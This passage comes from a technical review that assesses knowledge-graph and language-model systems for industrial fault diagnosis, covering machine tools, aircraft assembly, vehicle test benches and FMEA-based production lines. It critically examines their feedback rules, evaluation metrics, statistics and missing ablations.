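The system learns by giving each path in the graph a weight, and it retrieves paths with higher weights first. When a user gives no feedback on an answer, the system raises the weight of its path, presumably on the assumption that a satisfied user has no cause to complain. But the engineer may also have given no feedback because they ignored the advice and found the cause alone, because the shift ended, or because the vibration stopped for a day and then came back.

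In the vibrating-axis example, suppose the belt is the cause in three of ten cases on these machines and the bearing in the other seven, but the belt path has a weight of 1.1 and the bearing path 1.0. The system then suggests the belt first. Each answer without feedback adds 0.1.

The system suggests the belt for each of the next ten faults. Three users find a loose belt, tighten it and send no feedback. The other seven find nothing wrong with the belt. Five of them repair the bearing without telling the system, and two report the error. The eight users who send no feedback add 0.8 to the belt path, which brings it to 1.9. The bearing path stays at 1.0 because the system never suggested it, so the belt path's lead grows from 0.1 to 0.9 even though it was right only three times out of ten.

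Reports can slow this down. Let p be the share of cases in which a path is right and r the share of wrong answers that users report. Suppose that an answer without feedback adds δ to the weight, that a report leads to a deduction of the same size, and that users send no feedback on correct answers. The average change in weight per answer is then

δ × (1 − 2(1 − p)r)

In the example, p is 0.3 and r is 2/7, which gives an average gain of 0.06 per answer. The belt path's weight still rises to 1.7. It would fall only if users reported more than 71% of the wrong answers, which few busy maintenance teams would do.

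Because feedback can be wrong, Liu and colleagues describe a two-stage review. A language model first filters out low-value feedback. Experts then examine the rest, and the paths they approve enter the graph. This protects the graph from a user who confidently reports the wrong cause. In the example, the experts could act on the two reports but would never learn of the five users who said nothing. The filter could also discard a short but correct complaint such as "wrong, was bearing".

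The paper also gives a second, safer description of the rule. The system raises the weight of paths that "effectively resolved issues" according to engineers and users, and experts review paths that engineers identify as problematic. A lack of feedback would then add no weight, and the belt path would gain weight only from confirmed repairs. Anyone copying the design should use this second version.

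Conversation may also provide some protection. If the user answers "the belt is tight", the system could treat that as feedback on the belt path. Work orders are a better source of feedback because the engineer normally records the cause once the machine is running again. Liu and colleagues already extract new cases from them. If the system also compared each work order with its earlier answer, it could credit a correct diagnosis without having to interpret a user's silence.

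### How prefix-tuning adds the graph to an aircraft-assembly model

A different team, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2024), built the aircraft-assembly system mentioned earlier as an example of training a model on a graph's content. *Joint Knowledge Graph and Large Language Model for Fault Diagnosis* applies it to functional testing, in which technicians check that an aircraft's systems work after assembly. The model receives knowledge from the graph through both retrieval and prefix-tuning.

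Prefix-tuning works on attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different parts of a text. At each layer of the model, the current word has a query q, and each available position i has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. All of these are lists of numbers. The layer calculates a weighted average of the values:

output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

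Here d is the length of the query and of each key. The better a key matches the query, the more its value counts. Prefix-tuning places additional keys and values, which don't correspond to any words, ahead of the input. Training adjusts them to improve the model's answers.

Training only the prefix leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so there are far fewer parameters to train. For example, if a model has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and the keys and values in each layer have 4,096 numbers each per position, a prefix of 20 positions has 20 × 32 × 2 × 4,096 numbers, or about 5.2 million. This is less than 0.1% of the model. Liu, Qian and colleagues add that the prefix makes it possible to reconfigure the model while it is in use.

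Embeddings represent the graph's entities and relations as lists of numbers, which are meant to let connected facts influence the prefix. If the graph contains the triple (low hydraulic pressure, caused by, worn seal), a successfully trained prefix makes the model more likely to mention the seal when a technician describes low pressure, even if the triple is not in the prompt. Retrieval then adds the relevant records, which the reader can check.

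Using both methods can give the model conflicting information. If engineers discover that a loose fitting, not the seal, usually causes the low pressure, retrieval will use the corrected record at once, but the prefix will keep biasing the model towards the seal until someone repeats the training.

### What the 98.5% counts

Liu, Qian and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.5% "for fault diagnosis and troubleshooting schemes" in experiments on practical industrial scenarios. The figure covers both finding the source of a fault and obtaining a solution, which they group under the term "fault localization", so it is not directly comparable with scores for naming a component alone.

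What the 98.5% score means also depends on what counts as a correct answer. An answer might count because it matches the stored record or because the recommended repair worked, and the first standard is much easier to meet. In functional testing, where technicians follow the same procedure on one aircraft after another, a few familiar faults may account for most cases. A system that almost always retrieves the right record would be useful there, but the same score on faults missing from the graph would be far more impressive. Readers can't tell from the score alone which kind of fault the system handled.

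Marandi and colleagues attribute the result to reasoning over subgraphs. This attribution gives the graph more credit than the figure supports, because the system combines a trained prefix, retrieved records and knowledge already in the language model. Separating their effects would take an ablation that removes each part in turn.

### GUIDE adds a check before the repair

*GUIDE* (Wang, Tong and Zhuang, 2026) addresses a similar problem, faults in aircraft engine assembly. Its graph includes the operation that verifies a suspected cause, which is missing from the seven machine-tool types. A complete chain runs from the symptom to a candidate cause, a check and then a corrective measure. For the vibrating axis, the technician could learn from such a chain how to measure bearing wear before ordering a new bearing.

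GUIDE first finds the region of the graph relevant to the symptom. Within that region, it follows causal links, using only relations the ontology permits, and ranks the resulting chains. It then adds the highest-ranked chains to the prompt in diagnostic order. After the model writes its recommendation, GUIDE checks its claims against the retrieved evidence and the permitted relations to reduce unsupported explanations and remedies.

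In experiments on 286 real fault records, GUIDE outperformed a language model without retrieval, text retrieval, another graph-retrieval method and a knowledge graph designed for root causes. The machine-tool study needed comparisons like these. GUIDE scored 0.913 for faithfulness, 0.910 for answer relevance and 0.155 for noise sensitivity (lower is better).

Part of the gain in faithfulness may come from the final check rather than the graph, since a system that looks for unsupported claims before it answers should score well on a measure that counts them. The fairest comparison for GUIDE would be ordinary text retrieval with a similar check.

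### Faithful answers and correct diagnoses

The names of GUIDE's three measures match those in Ragas, a toolkit for evaluating systems that retrieve information. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, calculate faithfulness by having a language model split an answer into short statements and decide whether each one follows from the retrieved text:

faithfulness = supported statements / all statements

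For answer relevance, a model reads the answer and writes questions that the answer would fit. The score is the average similarity between those questions and the one actually asked. Es and colleagues state that the measure does not account for whether the answer is factually correct. Neither calculation uses the true cause of the fault.

Noise sensitivity needs a reference answer. Ragas' *Noise Sensitivity* page defines it as the number of incorrect claims divided by all claims in the answer, with a further check on whether each claim can be traced to the retrieved text.

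The measures can diverge widely. In a hypothetical example, an engine's rotor vibrates during a test run because someone fitted a blade in the wrong position, but the graph links this symptom only to unevenly tightened bolts. If the model reports exactly what it retrieved, its answer matches the graph but gives the wrong cause.

| Claim in the answer | Supported by the graph | Correct for this engine |
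|---|---|---|
| The rotor vibrates during the test run | Yes | Yes |
| Unevenly tightened bolts are the cause | Yes | No |
| Measuring the bolts' torque will confirm this | Yes | No |
| Retightening the bolts will stop the vibration | Yes | No |

If the evaluator accepts the recorded link as support, faithfulness is 4/4, or 1.0. Answer relevance will also be high, because the answer addresses the question. Only noise sensitivity reflects the mistake, with a score of 3/4, or 0.75. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) also notes that an answer can be faithful to an incorrect retrieved context.

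GUIDE's 0.155 is therefore its most informative score. If Wang and colleagues used the Ragas formula, roughly one claim in six or seven was wrong, but the score doesn't show how many diagnoses were wrong. In 100 answers of ten claims each, 155 claims would be wrong. Those errors could all be in minor details of the checks and remedies, or they could include the root cause in every answer. A technician mainly needs to know whether the named cause is right, which requires counting the wrong causes separately.

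The difference between support and correctness is large in practice. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight text-retrieval systems on 4,162 questions from fields such as finance and biomedicine. The retrieved text supported between 88 and 96% of the claims in the answers, but only 52 to 62% of the claims agreed with the reference answers. The second range somewhat understates correctness, because a true claim counts as incorrect if the reference answer leaves it out. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3, are also old now.

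Ru and colleagues also found that incorrect claims drawn from relevant passages made up 26 to 37% of all claims, while those from irrelevant passages made up only about 4 to 6%. They conclude that models tend to treat a relevant passage as wholly reliable. This applies closely to fault records, because a record can match the symptom but give the wrong cause. Stricter instructions did not solve the problem. When the prompt explicitly asked for faithful answers that used the context well and ignored noise, faithfulness rose from 92.2 to 93.6%, but noise sensitivity also rose, from 35.4 to 38.1%.

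Faithfulness scores from different studies may not measure the same thing. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a definition that penalises only claims that contradict the retrieved text. Systems with retrieval scored 0.893 to 0.902, while a run with no retrieved text scored 0.978 because there was nothing to contradict. Under the definition of Es and colleagues, no claim in that run would have had support.

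Faithfulness is still useful. The Ragas score agreed with human judges in 95% of comparisons between pairs of answers based on 50 Wikipedia pages, so it can measure quite reliably whether the source text supports an answer, at least for ordinary prose. Such support helps an engineer, who can open the record behind each claim and judge whether it fits the machine.

### Faults that have no record

The retrieval design can fail in two ways when a fault is new. If the symptom is familiar and only the cause is new, the system retrieves a matching record and returns a cause that is well supported by past records but wrong, as in the engine example. If the symptom is also new, there may be no matching record. The system may then use the closest recorded symptom, or the model may answer from its general knowledge.

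A model's general knowledge will sometimes correctly identify a cause that isn't in the graph. For example, a capable model might well suggest that a misplaced blade is making a rotor vibrate. But the graph doesn't support that claim, so it lowers the faithfulness score, and a strict check of claims against evidence would remove it. A system that answers only from past records cannot be both faithful and correct about an unrecorded cause. At best, it can report that no record fits, or present the model's idea as an unsupported suggestion.

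The checks in GUIDE's chains can help a technician notice a new fault. If the graph lists three possible causes and the checks rule out all three, the fault probably has a cause outside the graph. The machine-tool system has no separate entity type for checks, so a user may discover this only after trying three repairs.

Knowledge from ladder diagrams does not depend on past cases. The diagram shows which conditions trigger the coolant alarm, so the graph can direct a technician to the flow switch and the overload relay the first time the alarm goes off. But the system can retrieve the reason the flow stopped only after an engineer has found it, on this machine or another, and recorded it in a work order.

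Liu, Zhou and colleagues state that their learning mechanism improves the diagnosis of new fault types, but they report no test of this. They could easily run one with their 41 scenarios by deleting the records for ten of the faults and asking about all 41. They could then count how often the system reports that it has no matching record and how often it recommends the wrong repair without a caveat.

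## Vehicle test benches: combining sensor evidence, a graph and similar cases

A system that depends on past fault records is of little help when a fault is new. Ouarrad and colleagues reduce this dependence in their work on car test benches. Along with similar past cases, their language model receives measurements of how far each sensor signal has moved from normal and facts from a knowledge graph that links signals to possible fault locations. They injected every fault, so they know where each one began.

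### A controller connected to a simulated car

Carmakers have to test the software in a car's electronic control units before anyone drives with it. Hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) testing connects a real controller to a fast computer that simulates the engine, the rest of the vehicle, the driver and the road. The controller receives simulated sensor readings and sends back commands, much as it would in a moving car. Ouarrad and colleagues' bench uses a programmable prototype unit instead of the production controller.

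Engineers can use such a bench to create faults that would be dangerous in traffic. *Hardware-in-the-Loop-Based Real-Time Fault Injection Framework for Dynamic Behavior Analysis* (Abboush, Bamal and colleagues, 2022) describes software that alters signals on the data bus between the simulator and the controller. It can imitate nine types of fault, including a constant offset, noise, a frozen value, a delay and a gain fault, which multiplies a signal by a constant factor. With a gain fault, an engine speed of 2,000 rpm might reach the controller as 3,000. The controller reacts to the false value, and the effects spread through the simulated car.

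Engineers can also repeat exactly the same drive without the fault. Ouarrad and colleagues compare each faulty recording with a healthy run moment by moment, because a high engine speed may be normal on a hill and abnormal at a traffic light. A factory can seldom repeat a shift exactly, so it would need another source of normal values. *S2S-FDD* (Li and Zhao, 2026) estimates them from 500 samples of normal operation.

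### Turning a recording into evidence

Each of Ouarrad and colleagues' recordings lasts about 77 seconds, with 100 samples per second. The fault is active from roughly second 12 to second 47, and the analysis covers seconds 15 to 45. They split this period into windows, apparently six of five seconds each. For every signal j and window W, the software calculates a z-score, which measures the average shift relative to the signal's usual variation:

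zⱼ(W) = |mean of xⱼ − mean of xⱼʰ| / max(σⱼʰ, ε)

Here xⱼ is the signal in the faulty run, xⱼʰ is the same signal in the healthy run, and σⱼʰ is the standard deviation of xⱼʰ. The small constant ε prevents a signal that barely varies in the healthy run from getting an enormous score.

In the battery fault described earlier, for example, the battery's voltage was 23 V too low on average and its temperature 3.2 °C too high. The small rise in temperature has a published z-score of 15.8 and the large drop in voltage only 2.35, which implies divisors of about 0.2 °C and 9.8 V.

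The software also calculates a z-score for the largest deviation in the window and combines the two z-scores into one abnormality score. Ouarrad and colleagues don't state the weights, but their published examples fit weights of 60% for the average shift and 40% for the largest deviation, with a maximum score of 20.

The time at which each signal first becomes abnormal is also evidence, since a fault should affect its own signal before others. These times are less useful than they could be because the analysis starts about three seconds after the fault. In the battery example, the five highest-scoring signals all have a first abnormal time of 15.00 seconds, when the analysis begins.

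The language model receives a short report of these results instead of the recording. A five-second engine window contains about 7,000 sensor values, while the whole prompt averages about 1,500 tokens (word fragments). Several studies outside vehicle testing support this choice. *KairosVL* (2026) reports that series written as text used very many tokens, and that models sometimes copied so much of the data into their answers that they hit the length limit. Charts of the same data gave better results. In *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), Gemma-3 27B, the model that Ouarrad and colleagues came to prefer, answered 49.7% of questions about heart signals correctly from a chart and 42.1% from the numbers. *Beyond Tokenization* (2026) found that a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, struggled to locate anomalies in series given as digits, and attributes this to the form of the data rather than to weak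 reasoning.

A summary can also omit information that the diagnosis needs. In *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models*, Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch (2026) trained four small language models on written summaries of signals from a petrol-engine bench, without a knowledge graph. The best two identified 31 of 38 faults (81.6%). Models from different families kept confusing the same two faults, both of which disturb the accelerator-pedal signal and have similar summaries. The study concludes that the information needed to distinguish them was lost when the signals were converted to text. A graph of which signal belongs to which component could not restore that information.

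The direction of a deviation is easy to lose in this way. In one of Li and Zhao's tests, on the Cranfield flow rig, the water line was blocked, but a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, attributed the fault to the air line because the air pressure was abnormal. The pressure had fallen, whereas a blocked air line would have raised it. The z-score has the same weakness, because it treats a rise and a fall of equal size alike. Ouarrad and colleagues therefore also record the plain difference, with its sign.

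### How the graph and past cases rank the candidates

The graph links each candidate location to three groups of signals. For the high-voltage battery, the primary signal is the battery's voltage. Direct signals, such as its state of charge, also belong to the battery. Propagation signals belong to parts that a battery fault can disturb, such as the electric motor. For each candidate location c, the software adds up the evidence from the three groups:

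S_evid(c) = w_p S_p(c) + w_d S_d(c) + w_g S_g(c)

The primary and direct signals have the largest weights, so that a strong downstream effect cannot outweigh clear evidence at the source. Ouarrad and colleagues do not publish the weights. With invented weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for primary, direct and propagation evidence, a battery with evidence of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 scores 0.73. A motor with 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 scores only 0.45, even though its propagation evidence is stronger.

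The software then looks for similar windows in other recordings. It treats the z-scores of each window as a list of numbers and compares the lists by cosine similarity, the measure that Root-KGD uses to match disturbance patterns. The known fault locations of the retrieved windows produce a second score, S_ret(c), and the final ranking combines the two:

S(c) = α S_evid(c) + (1 − α) S_ret(c)

The constant α, also unpublished, determines how much the sensor evidence and the graph count compared with past cases. It is higher for the electric vehicle, which has fewer past cases.

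The language model is first used at this stage. Its prompt contains the strongest deviations, the relevant facts from the graph, the similar cases, a few worked examples and the candidates ranked by S(c). The prompt omits the name of the recording because it would reveal the answer. The model returns its own ranking of three locations, a confidence level, a likely propagation path and a short explanation. Ordinary software checks that the locations are on the permitted list, then combines the rankings from all windows of a recording in a vote that gives more weight to higher-ranked locations.

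### Results on 13 recordings

The test data consist of 13 recordings, each with a single gain fault. The petrol engine has five fault locations (accelerator pedal, brake pedal, steering wheel, engine speed and throttle), with two recordings of each at different gains. The electric vehicle has three (high-voltage battery, rear motor speed and steering), with one recording of each.

Ouarrad and colleagues first compared five open models with 24 to 70 billion parameters. Gemma-3 27B and Qwen3 32B tied for first, with a top-1 accuracy of 90% on engine windows and 94% on electric-vehicle windows. The engine figures are all multiples of 5%, so this comparison probably used only 20 engine windows. A larger test used Gemma, the faster of the two, and excluded all windows of the recording being tested from the past cases and worked examples.

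| Gemma-3 27B in the larger test | Petrol engine | Electric vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Possible fault locations | 5 | 3 |
| Top-1 accuracy expected from guessing | 20% | 33% |
| Windows | 60 | 18 |
| Top-1 accuracy per window | 83.3% | 94.4% |
| Top-3 accuracy per window | 91.7% | 100% |
| Recordings correct after voting | 10 of 10 | 3 of 3 |

The top-3 score of 100% for the electric vehicle is uninformative because there are only three possible locations, so a list of three always includes the right one. The top-1 scores are far above chance, and the model achieved them without training on these faults.

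Voting suits a test bench, where engineers usually analyse a complete recording. It corrects occasional errors but not consistent ones. For the engine, the model was wrong in 10 of 60 windows, but the errors were spread out enough that the vote was correct for every recording. If those errors had fallen in two recordings, five in each, and had named the same wrong location each time, the vote would have been correct for only 8 of the 10 recordings.

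### What the language model and the graph contributed

The results include no run without the language model and none without the graph. The software ranks the candidates by S(c) before the model receives them, so without the first of these runs we can't tell whether the model improves the diagnosis. If S(c) alone would have been right in 40 of the 60 engine windows, the model helped considerably, but if it would have been right in 55, the model made the diagnosis worse. Ouarrad and colleagues could find out without new recordings by scoring the S(c) rankings they already have.

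The model seems to have relied heavily on the ranking it received. One of Gemma's published explanations for diagnosing engine speed cites its position in the ranking, ahead of the throttle and the accelerator pedal, as part of the evidence. Gemma and Qwen also have identical results on all seven accuracy measures in both vehicles, as they would if both had simply repeated the supplied order. The other three models did worse than Gemma and Qwen on both vehicles and did not all match the supplied order, since their scores differed.

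By contrast, Li and Zhao's system gives its model descriptions of deviations and of known faults but no ranked candidates. On 13 cases from the flow rig, accuracy ranged from 23% to 77% depending on the model, and even a model with 72 billion parameters reached only 31%. Ouarrad and colleagues' five models all scored between 80% and 94%. The two studies used different faults and sets of models, but the narrower range suggests that the software that runs before the model did much of the diagnosis.

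The order of a list can itself influence a language model. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* that models which rank text passages are less likely to move a passage to the top if it appears late in the list. The effect may be weaker with five candidates than with their 20 passages. Shuffling the candidates in the prompt would be an easy way to check whether their order affects the result.

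Other systems provide mixed evidence on whether a language model improves such a ranking. Kim found no consistent advantage over the better single source in any of the four datasets that allowed the comparison. In *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails*, Muhammad, Pham and colleagues (2026) used data that include water-treatment plants and a building's heating and ventilation. When all methods ranked the same candidates, with the true cause always among them, a language model with a short written description of the system beat the best other method by 7 to 18 percentage points. A likely reason for the difference is that Kim's specialist was already good, while the statistical methods in the industrial part of Muhammad and colleagues' study usually ranked the cause wrongly. Without a score for S(c) alone, we can't tell which situation the test bench resembles.

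The electric vehicle provides the best evidence about the graph. Each of its locations has only one recording, so excluding that recording leaves no past case of the same fault, and every case the software retrieves supports a wrong location. In the invented example, suppose the battery is at fault and all retrieved cases point to the motor, so that S_ret is 0 for the battery and 1 for the motor. With α at 0.8, the battery still scores higher than the motor (0.584 to 0.560), but with α at 0.7 it scores lower (0.511 to 0.615). The model identified the right location in 17 of 18 windows under these conditions, so the correct answers must have come from the sensor evidence and its link to a location, not from past cases.

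Past cases could help more with the engine, where one other recording of the same fault remains. Even there, retrieval alone ranked the correct location in the top three every time but first only 50% of the time.

But the useful part of the graph may be very small. In both examples for which Ouarrad and colleagues publish detailed scores, choosing the candidate whose own signal deviates most would have been enough. In one, engine speed had the maximum score of 20, against 1.8 for the throttle and 1.7 for the brake pedal. In the other, battery voltage scored 5.2, and neither of the other two candidates' signals was among the five highest. This rule needs a list that matches signals to locations, but no propagation links. The model might not even need the list, because a signal name such as "V_Bat_HV" suggests a battery.

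The short list of candidates also makes the task easier. In the battery example, the deviation score was 5.202 for the DC link voltage and 5.204 for the battery voltage. If the DC link had also been a candidate, the rule could hardly have separated the two, and the diagnosis would have had to rely on the propagation links.

### Faults that hide from their own sensor

A gain fault usually changes the signal at its own location, which suits a score that gives most weight to that signal. If a signal is delayed but otherwise correct, its five-second average may hardly change, so the fault is less obvious. Control loops can also hide a fault. When a sensor reads too low, the controller may adjust the process until the reading looks normal, and the fault then shows only in other signals.

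Muhammad and colleagues measured how often the true cause was among the 15 signals with the largest upward deviations. It was in 98 to 100% of cases in cloud software, where the injected faults strongly raise the faulty service's own measurements, compared with 35 to 64% in the industrial systems. The gain faults on the test bench seem closer to the cloud cases, so the accuracy reported there may not carry over to faults that control loops hide. Propagation links could be more useful for such faults than they were on the test bench, but Ouarrad and colleagues give them the least weight.

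### How certain 13 correct recordings can be

Thirteen correct answers out of 13 do not show that the system is always right. A system with a true accuracy of 90% would get all 13 right about a quarter of the time. An exact 95% confidence interval extends down to the accuracy p at which a perfect result would still occur 2.5% of the time:

p¹³ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/13) ≈ 0.75

The data are therefore compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 75%. Calculated separately, the lower limits are 69% for the engine's 10 recordings and 29% for the electric vehicle's three, which is below the 33% expected from guessing.

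Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, explain why the usual formula fails with so few cases. The formula estimates uncertainty from the variation in the results, so it gives a margin of zero when all 13 answers are correct. They also consider the exact method somewhat too cautious and recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For a perfect score on n recordings, the Wilson interval's lower limit is n / (n + 3.84), which gives 77% for 13 recordings and 44% for three.

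Treating the 78 windows as separate tests to get a narrower interval would be wrong. Windows from one recording share the same fault, gain and drive, so a model that gets one right will probably get the next right too. Bowyer and colleagues describe the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. Even the 13 recordings are not fully independent, because the engine recordings come in pairs with the same fault location. Counting each of the eight locations once lowers the exact limit to 63%.

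These intervals apply only to further recordings with the same vehicles, the same locations and a single gain fault. Ouarrad and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is small and that simultaneous faults would be harder to separate. They plan to test larger datasets, other fault types and simultaneous faults.

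## Production lines: a language model builds the graph and another method finds the cause

Ouarrad and colleagues' test benches have only eight possible fault locations in total. An assembly line can fail in many more ways. Before production starts, engineers usually list many of them in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In Okazaki and colleagues' system, a language model combines FMEA tables from several lines into one graph, and a graph neural network ranks the possible causes of a new failure.

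### Why tables from different lines do not match

Besides listing failures, causes and effects, many FMEA teams rate the risk. Bahr, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge graph enhanced retrieval-augmented generation for failure mode and effects analysis*, describe a scheme in which the severity of the effect, the probability of the cause and the difficulty of detection each get a rating from 1 to 5:

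risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A failure rated 4, 2 and 3 scores 24, and failures with higher scores get attention first. Okazaki and colleagues leave these ratings out because they are often preliminary or missing when a line is new.

A gripper wears out in much the same way whatever it picks up, so one line's table should be useful on another. But the tables are hard to combine, partly because engineers use words differently and working practices vary. Fujiu, Okazaki and colleagues (2025), in *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems*, note that people on production sites use "station", "module" and "process" interchangeably. If one robot fits several parts, some engineers call each part a process, while others use the word for the robot's whole sequence of movements. *The reduction of irregularities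 in the use of "process FMEA"* (2010) examined ten FMEAs from each of seven car-parts suppliers and found irregularities in how the suppliers developed them.

Equipment also differs. *A Framework to Support Failure Cause Identification in Manufacturing Systems*, an earlier paper by Okazaki, Shirafuji and colleagues (2023), gives the example of the entry "wear on transfer rails" when the line under diagnosis has no such rails. The software looks for similar equipment in its ontology, finds belt conveyors and screw conveyors, and keeps "wear on belt conveyor" because the line has a belt.

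The order of the steps matters because failures spread downstream. Suppose one line applies adhesive before it places a chip and another applies it afterwards. If a chip sits crooked immediately after placement, too much adhesive could be the cause on the first line but not on the second. A search for similar wording would suggest excess adhesive as the cause on both.

### Giving the tables a common vocabulary

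Okazaki and colleagues collected 1,213 records from 11 sets of FMEA tables, covering work such as chip assembly, machining and packing. GPT-4o extracts up to four items from each description: an action, a state, a component and a parameter. Two invented entries show the result.

| Worksheet entry | Action | State | Component | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuck slips while gripping the chip | gripping | slip | chuck | none |
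| Robot hand grips with insufficient force | gripping | insufficient | robot hand | force |

Ordinary string matching then finds the most similar classes in the ontology for each item. The language model must choose one of them or, if none fits, propose a new class under an existing one. If "chuck" and "robot hand" both end up under "gripper", the two entries are connected even though their wording differs. The 2025 ontology had 97 classes, and the graph had 4,253 nodes and 9,341 links.

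Letting the model add a class prevents it from forcing an unusual part into the wrong category. It could also undo some of the standardisation, for instance if the model made "pick-up head" a new class when it belonged under "gripper".

Okazaki and colleagues checked the extraction against annotations for samples of 50 failure descriptions and 50 function descriptions. The F1 score, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that were extracted, was at least 0.94 for actions, states and components. Scores for parameters were lower, at 0.857 for failures and 0.791 for functions. For example, the model labelled the connector in "connector inspection by camera" as a parameter, although it is the component being inspected. Worksheet entries are short, so these scores may not hold for sources such as nuclear system logic or control drawings.

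The language model mainly has to name things consistently here, because the worksheet's columns already show which cause an expert assigned to each failure.

### How the network predicts a missing cause

Link prediction estimates whether a link missing from a graph should be there. Suppose one line's table lists a worn chuck as a cause of misaligned circuit boards, but nobody has recorded it as a cause of misaligned chips on another line. Both failures are linked to "misalignment" and "placing", so the network can predict that a worn chuck might also cause the chip misalignment.

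Okazaki and colleagues use a relational graph convolutional network. Each node starts with a list of numbers that represents its wording and type. The network updates each list by combining it with the lists of neighbouring nodes, using different weights for each type of relation. It does this twice, so each final list reflects nodes up to two links away.

The network then scores a possible triple, such as (misaligned chip, has cause, worn chuck), from the lists for its three parts:

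link score = Re(Σₖ hₖ rₖ t̄ₖ)

Here h, r and t are the lists for the first entity, the relation and the second entity. Their entries are complex numbers, t̄ₖ is tₖ with the sign of its imaginary part reversed, and Re takes the real part of the sum. Complex numbers allow the score to depend on the direction of a link. For example, if each list has one number, with h = 1, r = i and t = i, the score is 1 × i × (−i) = 1. Swapping the two entities gives i × i × 1 = −1. The network can therefore learn that a worn chuck causes misalignment without also learning that misalignment causes a worn chuck.

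Process order enters as a second term:

total score = link score + λ × order score

In the 2025 settings, λ is 0.6. The order score is 1 if the two process steps are in a plausible order, −1 if they have no connection in the process flow and −0.1 if their relation is unknown. Overlapping steps get a reduced positive score. Suppose a chip is misaligned, and the possible causes are a worn chuck in the pick-up step, with a link score of 1.2, and a fault in an unconnected step, with a link score of 1.9. The order term changes these scores to 1.8 and 1.3, so the chuck ranks first.

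The network trains on each recorded triple along with five others labelled false, which the software makes by replacing the second entity at random. It learns to score the recorded triples higher. A random replacement will occasionally produce a real cause that no engineer wrote down, and the network then learns to give that cause a low score.

When a new failure occurs, the language model extracts its action, state, component and parameter in the same way. The network scores the candidate causes, and a final step ranks causes from earlier processes higher. The procedure takes about 14 seconds, which is fast enough for a technician who is about to inspect the line.

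### Results for three failures

The test line assembles pressure sensors for cars. Two experienced operators listed the known causes of three failures: a chip misaligned during placement, a failed attempt to grasp a chip, and a visual inspection that rejects good parts. Each failure had 10 to 23 causes. Okazaki and colleagues split their data into 81% for training, 9% for validation and 10% for testing, but they compared the methods using only the operators' lists for these three failures.

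The main measure is F1@20. Precision is the share of the first 20 suggestions that are on the operators' list, recall is the share of the list that those suggestions cover, and F1@20 is their harmonic mean. For a list of c causes and m matches, it simplifies to

F1@20 = 2m / (20 + c)

A list that matches nine of a failure's 16 causes scores 18/36, or 0.5. The maximum score is often below 1. For a failure with ten causes, even a list containing all ten scores 0.667.

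Okazaki and colleagues compared their method with two others. One, based on Bahr and colleagues' design, retrieves the 20 most similar failure entries as text and has GPT-4o write candidate causes from them. The entries come from an FMEA graph, but the language model chooses the causes. The other is a standard graph network without the common vocabulary or process order. In the October 2025 version of the study, F1@20 was 0.267 for text retrieval, 0.400 for the standard network and 0.523 for the full method.

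A later revision raises the standard network's score to 0.458 and leaves the full method's almost unchanged at 0.524, which cuts the full method's lead nearly in half. The revision also reports nDCG@20, which gives more credit for matches near the top of the list and has a maximum of 1. The match counts below are calculated from the published precision and added up over the three failures.

| Version of the graph network | Matches in first 10 (of 30) | Matches in first 20 (of 60) | F1@20 | nDCG@20 |
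|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14 | 25 | 0.458 | 0.559 |
| With common vocabulary | 20 | 25 | 0.465 | 0.669 |
| With common vocabulary and process order | 20 | 29 | 0.524 | 0.719 |
| Same, trained on the target line's tables only | 16 | 23 | 0.422 | 0.610 |

The common vocabulary, which the language model contributed, added no matches to the first 20 suggestions but moved six into the first ten. This barely affects F1@20, but it would save time for a technician who works down the list. Process order added four matches, all in the second ten. There were only three failures, so a single failure could account for all four of these matches.

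Tables from the other lines also helped, adding six matches in the first 20. However, the target line's own tables seem to have been in the training data throughout, so the test does not show how well the method would work on a line without an FMEA.

Text retrieval had 13 matches in the first ten and an nDCG@20 of 0.450. Its top suggestion for the cause of false detections was "false detection". But it beat the standard graph network on one of the three failures, by 0.555 to 0.422 on nDCG@20, so a trained network on a graph isn't always better. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might choose better causes from the same entries.

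Okazaki and colleagues write that the full method also made a mistake, ranking "camera misalignment" first for the misaligned chip although no camera takes part in that step. They blame a process description that did not list the components involved. The reported mistake conflicts with their results table, in which the first suggestion is correct for all three failures.

### Expected causes and actual causes

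The operators' lists contain causes that could produce each failure, but usually only one of them is responsible for a given occurrence. The network receives a description of the failure and no sensor data, so if two chips are misaligned for different reasons but their descriptions match, it ranks the causes the same way for both. The scores therefore measure how good a checklist the method produces, not how high it would rank the actual cause.

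The training data and the answer key also consist largely of what experts expect. If the network outputs a real cause that neither operator thought of, that output counts as an error. The network cannot output a cause missing from every FMEA table.

Hospitals, which also use FMEA, have checked such expectations against reported incidents. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, the teams had foreseen the type of incident in 13 of 22 cases involving two antibiotics. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, an ordinary error. The teams' probability ratings also bore little relation to how often staff reported each failure. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a radiotherapy centre's FMEA failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents. Razouk, Liu and Kern (2023), in *Improving FMEA Comprehensibility via Common-Sense Knowledge Graph Completion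 Techniques*, also describe inadequate coverage of failures, causes and effects in industrial FMEAs, which they attribute to the limits of brainstorming. Engineers may still foresee more than hospital teams, because factory work is more repetitive.

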